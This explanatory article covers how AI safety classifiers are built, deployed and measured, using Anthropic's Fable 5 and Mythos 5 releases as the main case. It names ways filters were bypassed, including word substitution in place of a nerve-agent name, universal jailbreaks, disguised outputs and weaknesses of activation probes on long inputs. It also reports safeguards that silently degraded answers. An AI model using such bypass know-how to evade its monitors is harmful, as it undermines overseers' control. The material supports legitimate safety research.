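# How safety classifiers decide what users can get from an AI model

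## What safety classifiers are and why they matter to users

A safety classifier is an AI system, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that scores a request or a response for danger and can trigger a block. Companies that offer large AI models to the public place classifiers around the strongest ones. These classifiers mostly cover subjects in which a capable model could help someone do great damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. They also catch harmless requests, so a user may be refused, or get an answer from a weaker model, when the main model could have answered the question well.

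### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, describes them as two configurations of a single model with the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and a few other areas. It offered Mythos 5 at the same price per word, with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations, most of which defend important software.

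Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so any gap between what their users can get comes almost entirely from the safeguards. One of Anthropic's tests gives an idea of the gap's size. The company gave the model a collection of known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to build a working attack from one of them. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that took over when Fable 5's filters caught a cybersecurity request, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of these scores because its classifiers fired consistently on every cyber evaluation, and the company reasoned that a Fable 5 user would therefore do about as well as an Opus 4.8 user. In a more direct test described in the launch announcement, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks requests without passing them on, and the model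 made no progress on tasks of this kind.

Without filters, the model can write the Firefox attack about nine times in ten, but a member of the public can get it perhaps one time in eleven. The second figure measures reachable capability, which is what a given user can obtain from the deployed system.

It depends on how determined the user is. Nobody in the runs above tried a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a system to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried, it took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After roughly two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack in a row, though not reliably a complete one. The filters also protect only the service. Anthropic thought a well-resourced state that tried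 hard would have a significant chance of getting access to the model's unfiltered biology skills, for instance by stealing the weights.

How much of a model's capability users can reach also depends on the subject. By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any intervention, and in those the model performed as well as Mythos 5. But that figure is an average over all users. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a working biologist could use very little of Fable 5 at work. For some of these people, Anthropic planned trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users the same or a similar model with looser filters. Selected researchers would have the biology and chemistry filters lifted while the cybersecurity filters stayed on, which would create a third level of access to the same weights.

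### The path of a request

When a pharmacist attaches a drug leaflet and asks for a summary, the system first assembles everything the model will read: the message, the earlier conversation, the leaflet, and any relevant web pages or stored notes. Safety classifiers can check all of this. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover memory, files and search results as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

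Next, in the design described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an input classifier scores the request. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the request and the pharmacist sees no output.

Otherwise the main model begins to write, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Model-level refusal happens at this stage. The model has learned in training to decline some requests, and it does so in its own words. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user wanted to infer customers' ethnicity from identity-check selfies and apply a different fraud threshold to each group. Mythos 5 declined, explaining that the scheme was illegal in major jurisdictions, easy for fraudsters to exploit and ineffective against the actual problem. Anthropic ran the test without the deployment safeguards, so no classifier was involved.

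While the model writes, an output classifier estimates at each token whether the full response will be harmful. If the estimate passes the limit, the system cuts the response off, possibly in mid-sentence. The surrounding software has to act promptly when the classifier flags a response. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. One participant appeared to have beaten the whole system until the researchers traced the success to that fault.

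The stages are less distinct in newer systems. An exchange classifier reads the response together with the conversation that led to it. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter starts with a probe, a low-compute classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe passes suspicious traffic to a separate language model for further review. Such a filter can take many turns to flag an attempt. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

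The pharmacist gets the summary if no classifier has fired. Otherwise, the system refuses or, in Anthropic's own apps, hands the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Developers who build their own products on the model can usually work out what happened. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a classifier block and a model-level refusal are both labeled "refusal", and that another field names the classifier that fired. That field can be empty, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Customers of these products see only what the developer passes on.

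Classifiers block far more jailbreak attempts than the model does alone. In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and the model with classifiers blocked more than 95%, according to the company's summary of the research, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Classifiers also appear to stop more harmless requests. Mythos 5, with no classifiers, declined 0.03% of a set of prompts that were sensitive in subject but fine to answer, while Fable 5's classifiers fired in up to 5% of sessions. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts test prompts and the second counts real sessions, some of them presumably malicious. Still, when a Fable 5 user can't get an answer to a reasonable question, a classifier is much more likely to be the cause than a refusal by the model itself.

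### Boundaries, thresholds and errors

Before anyone can train a classifier, somebody has to decide what it should block. The policy boundary is the written line between content the system should allow and content it should block. In Anthropic's example, the boundary allows recipes for mustard but not recipes for mustard gas.

A safety classifier produces a score, and the system acts if that score is at or above a threshold chosen by the developer. Suppose a question about mixing cleaning products scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The user gets an answer if the threshold is 0.8 but is blocked if it is 0.6, even though the question and the written policy are the same.

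Any threshold will put some requests on the wrong side. Overblocking, or a false positive, means blocking or rerouting a request that the developer's own policy would allow, such as sending someone who asks what a blood test result means to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists questions about lab results among the everyday questions that Fable 5's first biology filter caught too often. Underblocking, also called a false negative or miss, means letting through something that the policy prohibits. In a public trial of Anthropic's filters in February 2025, some participants got past them by writing a harmless word such as "water" in place of the name of a nerve agent.

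Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful requests but wrongly block more benign ones. Some of these wrong blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it knows are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful requests get through. The company still counts these blocks as false positives.

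Some requests can't be sorted by their text alone because they are dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A request to find the weak points in a company's website looks the same whether it comes from the person who maintains the site or from someone who plans to rob the company. Medicine has many such cases. To develop captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A more accurate classifier can help only to a limited extent, because the developer still doesn't know who is asking or why. The developer can block everyone, allow everyone, or find some way to check identities.

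### From moderation filters to the filters of 2026

Email services and social networks used classifiers to catch spam, threats and pornography for years before AI companies adopted the same idea for their models. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model trained to label both prompts and responses against a written list of hazards. Its weights were open, so any developer could run and adapt it.

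These filters dealt with a wide range of unwanted content. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, were designed for the narrower and harder problem of withstanding skilled people who spend days trying to extract weapons information. The name refers to the written rules, or constitution, that a language model uses to generate the training examples. In the first trial, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. Anthropic then let the public test an improved version for a week, and after five days one team found a universal jailbreak.

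The technique went into commercial use with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, still aimed at a small set of uses. In an interview for Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described an effort to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" uses. He explained that it did not cover every weapon that might kill people without starting a pandemic.

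A year later, Anthropic no longer thought a short list was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it had begun to worry about well-resourced groups as well as lone amateurs. So Fable 5's filters covered most of biology and chemistry, offensive cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a rival on its answers, and some engineering work on rival large models. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal.

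Accepting this breadth let users get Fable 5 sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic had withheld the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public until better safeguards existed. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by further weeks or months for all users, including programmers and accountants. Anthropic has since added classifiers to lower-tier models, and its documentation from autumn 2026 lists six models that have them, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

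### Why developers use a separate system

One objection to relying only on a model's own training, without filters, is that trained refusals are too easy to bypass. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that when the company was preparing to release Opus 4, widely known jailbreaks could already bypass the refusals of most AI models.

Time also matters, because developers usually change a model's trained behaviour when they release a new model. Before the June 2026 launch, for instance, reviewers found that Mythos 5 gave specific guidance on taking illegal drugs too readily when a user presented the question as harm reduction. Anthropic patched this for Fable 5 with new standing instructions and left the training fix to future releases.

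Developers can change a classifier without changing the main model. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and an hour or two to evaluate, though deploying it could add days. The company expected to fix many newly found vulnerabilities within one to ten days. To test whether such quick fixes work, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks by date and trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Rewriting the policy takes longer. Revising Fable 5's biology rules in the summer of 2026 took several weeks and involved expert consultation, new training data and retraining.

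Separate filters take extra computing power to run, and the improved 2025 version added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve the model. Quick repairs can also make a filter block more harmless requests. In the trial with the split attack data, the share of questions wrongly blocked in an advanced biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Something similar happened in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

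## How the classifiers are built

A developer can train a safety classifier on thousands of labelled examples to apply one fixed policy, or give a general-purpose model the policy as text with each request and ask it whether the request complies. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples and has published most of the method, leaving out some details for security.

### Written rules

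Building a classifier starts with a constitution, which sets the boundary between harmful and harmless content. Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons. Its short section on harmful content covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly restricted chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on buying them.

The harmless side has more than a hundred entries. Many are ordinary chemistry, such as the colours of fireworks or how soap is made. Others have nothing to do with chemistry but share words with the harmful rules, such as purifying natural gas or ordering a product on Amazon, presumably so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag text just because it contains words like "purify" and "order". The list also includes phishing scams and school shootings, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons and other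 safeguards have to deal with other harms.

The harmless rules also help to catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples based on these rules, using the same pool of ordinary harmless text both times. Including the examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, probably because the researchers allow only a limited number of false alarms. A classifier that confuses darkroom chemicals with nerve agents needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

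### Examples made from the rules

The researchers generate the training data with a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to answer requests but not trained to refuse any. It writes requests that cover all the rules, then writes both harmful and harmless responses to them. The model still refuses sometimes, so another model removes refusals from the data, because the classifier might otherwise learn to label them as harmful.

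Next, the researchers create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, changing the standing instructions before them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. More data and more kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers better. The researchers also add harmless questions written by contractors.

More training data didn't always help. The 2025 prototype trained partly on model-generated attacks and supposedly benign counterparts. The researchers dropped this material from the later chemical-weapons version because the benign examples were too close to the content the rules define as harmful, which made it harder for the classifier to learn the difference.

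### Training, and stopping a response midway

To make the classifier, the researchers fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on the new examples. They got the best results from a model trained only to predict text. A model that had already been trained to be harmless did worse, probably because the earlier training still affected what it classified as harmful. For instance, it might treat all talk of explosives as harmful when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

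The input classifier receives the request inside a template that describes the task and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. It predicts how the sentence continues, and that prediction is its verdict.

The output classifier has a harder job, because it must judge a response that doesn't fully exist yet. The researchers add a small component, called a value head, that produces one score for every token. If the response so far consists of tokens t₁ to tₖ, the score is an estimate of

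p(the full response is harmful | t₁, …, tₖ).

During training, every token in a harmful response has the label "harmful", including tokens in a harmless opening paragraph. Training penalises the classifier at each token for the gap between its estimate and the label, so the classifier learns to predict from the opening whether a response will become harmful.

Suppose the scores after four successive sentences are 0.02, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.85, and the threshold is 0.8. The system lets the first three sentences through and stops during the fourth. It can't reverse this decision if later sentences turn out to be harmless, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each response. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers therefore gradually shift from using each token's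 separate score to using the highest score so far.

This kind of filter could recognise a harmful response but stop it too late. To check, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts and cut each one off where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the part the user would already have seen was harmful. The system didn't block a further 3.3% of attempts.

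Streaming also reduces accuracy. The unfinished-sentence method worked better than the value head for output classifiers too, but the researchers kept the value head because it made token-by-token scoring much simpler to implement.

### Testing on harmless traffic

The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the researchers wrote many more harmless rules, reset the thresholds and rewrote the examples in more ways. In a test on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with the model alone. The increase was about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

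Random traffic contains little chemistry, so the researchers also tested chemistry separately. In 1,000 real chatbot conversations about the subject, the main model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. Research chemists might therefore have run into this filter every day, even if students rarely noticed it.

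Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small classifiers handle advanced chemistry poorly. The researchers also improved the rules. They looked at what an earlier version had wrongly refused, wrote new rules defining such requests as harmless, and retrained the classifier. In preliminary experiments, this loop reduced false positives.

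### Reading both sides of the conversation

In January 2026 Anthropic presented a redesign called Constitutional Classifiers++, which made three changes. The first addressed a weakness in the older system, whose output classifier never saw the user's request. Attackers could therefore get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request.

The new exchange classifier checks the request along with the response. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this change cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers. It also increased the computation the filter requires by 50%.

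### The two-stage cascade

To bring the cost down, Anthropic put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

C = c₁ + r × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and r is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on.

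Suppose the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 100. If the first stage checks every exchange and sends 5% to the second, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per exchange. If the first stage's threshold for flagging is lowered so that it sends on 10%, the average rises to 11 units, which is still far below the 100 needed to run the second stage on everything.

A classifier working alone has to refuse whatever it flags, so each false alarm means a wrong refusal. In a cascade, the first stage sends whatever it flags to the next stage for a second check, or as Anthropic puts it, "escalates it to a manager". The first stage can therefore flag more readily. This uses extra computing power, but few users notice it.

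Anthropic tested its final system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for a second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the first stage had blocked exchanges on its own at the same setting, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, because it never sees an exchange that the first stage passes as harmless. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold, even though this causes many false alarms, as long as the developer can afford to run the second stage on every exchange it flags.

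### Probes that read the model's activations

The third change reduced the extra computation for the first stage to almost nothing. When the main model processes a token, it computes many thousands of activations and normally discards them after use. A linear probe reuses these activations, multiplying each by a learned weight and adding up the results to get a score, so the weighted sum is the only extra computation.

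According to published figures, a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts the gap at about a millionfold; the ratio depends on the size of the monitor being compared with the probe. In the formula for the cascade's compute, c₁ is therefore negligible. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the cascade uses about one-eighteenth as much compute as running the second stage on everything.

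A raw probe score fluctuates from token to token, so Anthropic averages it over 16 tokens in training and uses a similar running average in deployment. This keeps a single spike from stopping a response.

Labels cause another problem when two responses share the same harmless opening but only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening, since half the examples with this opening are labelled "harmful". Anthropic instead gives the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for giving a high harm score in a response that stays harmless.

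On about 7,000 exchanges with human attackers, the probe caught almost as many harmful responses as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which would have been a problem had it been used alone.

Anthropic's final system combines the two. For exchanges that the probe escalates, it calculates

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

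Each z is a logit, a way of writing a probability so that 0 means 50%, positive numbers mean "probably harmful" and negative numbers mean "probably harmless". Suppose the probe gives 2 (about 88% likely to be harmful) and the external classifier gives −3 (about 5%). The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. The external classifier greatly lowers the combined score, but the probe's score still counts, so the second stage is less independent than a fresh review would be.

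Combining scores helps because the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than the scores of two external classifiers did, and the combination caught more attacks than either part alone. Anthropic chose the best weights using the same data on which it reported the results, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. But equal weights did nearly as well, so the benefit doesn't depend on choosing the weights carefully.

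Google also uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that very long inputs were the main difficulty. A simple linear probe averages its score over the whole input, so one harmful request in a large amount of ordinary code barely changes the result. This probe missed 99% of such attacks. A probe that used the highest value of a running average missed only 1.7%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

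The researchers settled on a more elaborate probe that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. On long inputs, it missed 3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless inputs. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked, but required 22 times the resources. Anthropic cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when it compared its probes with other classifiers, while Google's long test inputs often approached a million tokens, so it is unclear how well Anthropic's probe handles inputs that long.

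Google's cascade relies more on the probe. Requests with very low probe scores go through, and those with very high scores are treated as attacks. Only requests with scores in between go to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of cascade made fewer errors than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

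Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its output. But in Google's tests, when another model had rewritten the attacks to make them harder to spot, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A probe seems safest as a first check that takes little compute, backed by a stronger one.

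### Four designs compared

Anthropic tested each stage of the redesign with paid attackers and on real traffic.

| Design | Computing cost of the filter (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100.0 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
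| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus external classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cost column compares the filters with each other, so the last design's 3.5 isn't the percentage it adds to the cost of running the main model. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the filters it published in 2025. Most of the saving came from the cascades. The exchange classifier made the filter more expensive, the first cascade cut the cost by about four-fifths, and the probe cut what remained by a factor of eight.

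A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give. Attackers found one such vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts.

The final system's rate is imprecise because it is based on only one vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced half the questions, paid larger rewards and showed attackers sample questions with the marking scheme. Those changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the comparison probably understates the new design's robustness. The evidence suggests that the final system is at least as robust as the older one, and probably more so, but the exact ratio between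 their rates is unreliable.

The refusal column counts every query that the filter refused, whether or not the refusal was warranted. The final design refused more than the plain cascade did, at 50 queries in every 100,000 instead of 36. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. Against the older design in this table, the drop is about a third. Either rate is tiny for most users, but these filters covered only a narrow set of weapons topics. An accurate design that takes little compute can still block a great deal when its constitution is broad, as biologists found with Fable 5.

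### Classifiers that read the policy each time

A trained classifier learns the boundary between allowed and prohibited content from examples, and it is not given the policy when it runs. To move that boundary, a developer has to make new examples and retrain the classifier.

In October 2025 OpenAI released an alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, as two open models that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict along with its reasoning. A games forum could write a rule against posts about cheating and use it the same day, without collecting labelled examples.

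A policy-reading classifier makes rules much easier to narrow, because a developer can try out an exception by editing a sentence. Narrowing a rule can reduce false positives. In September 2026, Anthropic began to let users of Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Partly because of this change, its new cybersecurity filters produced 60% fewer false positives than before, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Retraining can still be worth the effort. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

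Reading and reasoning take time and computing power. OpenAI uses an internal model of the same type, called Safety Reasoner, and in some launches safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. To save time and computing power, OpenAI also uses a cascade. In subjects such as biology, small trained classifiers pick out content on the topic, and Safety Reasoner judges only that content. Sometimes it does so while the user is already reading the response. This avoids a delay, but the user may see part of a harmful response before the system intervenes.

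OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models judged each item under several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger open model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than its policy-reading models. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even when given instructions and dozens of worked examples, didn't match a classifier trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

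A classifier can also receive a policy without following it. *AdaGuard* (2026) includes a comparison with Qwen3Guard-Gen, a widely used open classifier that accepts a policy as part of its input but keeps using the categories it learned in training. A developer who narrowed a rule in the policy might see no change in what the classifier blocked. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a training method meant to prevent this, which pairs the same content with different policies. The correct label changes with the policy, so the classifier has to use the policy to label the content correctly.

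*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter that lets developers turn categories such as violence or data leaks on or off and set the threshold for each request, without retraining. A hospital could use these settings to turn off a filter on sexual content, but developers can't use them to make an exception within a category, such as allowing someone to find a software flaw but not to exploit it.

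The difference in speed is shrinking. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) organises policies as a tree that developers can edit. Its classifier finds the branch that applies to a case, then judges the case by that branch's rules, without writing out any reasoning. It took 58 milliseconds on average, fast enough to check a request before the main model starts to answer. Its safety verdict was right in 93.7% of 7,033 test cases. It also chose the wrong branch in about 7% of cases, a mistake that a classifier with a single fixed policy can't make.

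## How wrong blocks and misses are counted

Jev-Guard's 93.7% accuracy counts two kinds of mistake together: marking harmless cases as unsafe and marking unsafe cases as harmless. Accuracy is a fair summary when a test set has many harmless and many unsafe cases, but it is close to useless on live traffic, where nearly every request is harmless and a filter that never blocked anything would almost always be right. Developers therefore count wrong blocks and misses separately.

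### Three rates

A filter can block a harmful exchange (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can also block a harmless exchange (a false positive) or let it through (a true negative). Three common measures combine these counts:

False positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

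The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter blocks. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are.

Here is an invented example. A service handles 10 million exchanges, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful exchanges and 9,999,900 harmless ones. A filter with 95% recall catches 95 of the harmful ones and misses 5. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also blocks about 5,000 harmless exchanges. Its precision is

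95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%,

so about 2% of its blocks are right.

This filter wrongly blocks only 1 in 2,000 harmless exchanges. But harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so far more of its blocks are wrong than right. The false positive rate would have to be about 50 times lower, at the same recall, for half of the blocks to be right. A single block is therefore weak evidence that the user meant harm.

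An average rate also doesn't show who gets the wrong blocks. If all 5,000 fall on microbiology, which makes up 1% of the traffic, the filter wrongly blocks 5% of the 100,000 microbiology exchanges. Users who never ask about microbiology see no wrong blocks. A microbiologist who has 20 such exchanges in a day has a 64% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, assuming that each exchange carries the same independent risk.

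### The ROC curve

The next table shows three possible thresholds for the classifier in the invented example. Recall and the false positive rate both rise as the threshold falls.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges blocked | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
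| 0.4 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 25 more harmful exchanges, with 160 additional wrong blocks for each one caught. Lowering it further to 0.4 catches only 4 more, with nearly 24,000 additional wrong blocks for each.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. At the highest threshold, the filter blocks nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. At the lowest, it blocks everything, so the curve ends in the top right. Random guessing would produce a straight diagonal line between those corners, while a good classifier's curve rises steeply near the left edge before flattening out.

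Changing the threshold moves a filter along its curve. Better training data or a larger classifier can improve the whole curve, so that the filter catches more harmful requests without wrongly blocking more harmless ones. A developer that announces fewer wrong blocks needs to report recall as well, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the classifier improved or the developer just raised the threshold.

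Researchers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. This number can be misleading for safety filters. A service that tolerates a false positive rate of 0.05% uses only the leftmost two-thousandth of the graph, where two classifiers with nearly the same total area can perform very differently.

### Exchanges, conversations and sessions

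A rate also depends on what the developer divides by. At 0.05% per exchange, a session of 100 independent exchanges has a

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

chance of at least one block. The same filter could therefore appear in one announcement as blocking 0.05% of exchanges and in another as interrupting about 5% of sessions.

In practice, blocks aren't independent, since someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. This clustering lowers the share of sessions affected but concentrates the blocks in those sessions. If each session had 100 exchanges and every interrupted session contained ten blocks, a block rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect only 0.5% of sessions.

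The share of sessions interrupted depends partly on session length. An interruption rate of 5% per session corresponds to about 0.05% per exchange if sessions last 100 exchanges, and about 0.5% if they last ten.

Anthropic has published four figures that readers might be tempted to line up as a trend.

| Published figure | What it counts | Traffic | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percentage points (2025) | Extra refused conversations, compared with the model alone | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Chemical weapons |
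| 0.073% (2026, earlier design) | Refused queries | Production traffic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| 0.05% (2026, newer design) | Queries the filter would have refused | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Under 5% (June 2026) | Sessions with an intervention | Early Fable 5 traffic | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, copying of the model |

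The 0.38 from Sharma and colleagues is a difference between two refusal rates, and the other three figures count every intervention, right or wrong, so none of the four is strictly a false positive rate. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores real traffic and the researchers record what it would have done. Weapons requests are probably so rare that most of those flags may well have been wrong, but the figure alone isn't enough to show that.

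The refusal rate also depends on the traffic used to measure it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the same system refused 0.038%.

The 0.073% and the 0.05% come closest to a fair comparison, because both count queries in production traffic and both filters cover the same kinds of weapon. Fable 5's "under 5%" counts whole sessions rather than queries, and its filter covers most of biology rather than a few weapons, so the higher figure doesn't mean that filters got a hundred times worse in six months. The published numbers don't show how much of the increase comes from each change.

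The Fable 5 figure also left out requests for help developing frontier language models. According to launch documents quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic's safeguards made the model less effective on these requests without telling the user or switching to another model, so a count of fallbacks would miss them. Anthropic soon reversed the policy and made these safeguards visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

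Later announcements give relative changes. Anthropic announced a cut of around 60% in how often Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters intervene per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. That could mean a fall from 50 interventions per 1,000 sessions to 20, or from 500 to 200. The policy changed at the same time, and some blocks that were correct under the old rules would be mistakes under the new ones, so interventions could fall even if the classifier's judgement did not improve.

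### Testing for wrong blocks

To count wrong blocks, a tester needs requests known to be harmless, which can come from real traffic. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model picked out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as those spent fixing a known flaw or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's filters did, but more than Claude Opus 5's did.

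This method is realistic, but it relies on the language model's labels, which have to be more accurate than the filter when wrong blocks are rare. For example, a filter might have an actual false positive rate of 0.05%, while the language model mislabels some attacks as defensive. If those attacks make up 1% of the "defensive" sample and the filter correctly blocks all of them, the measured rate is about 1.05%, which is 21 times too high.

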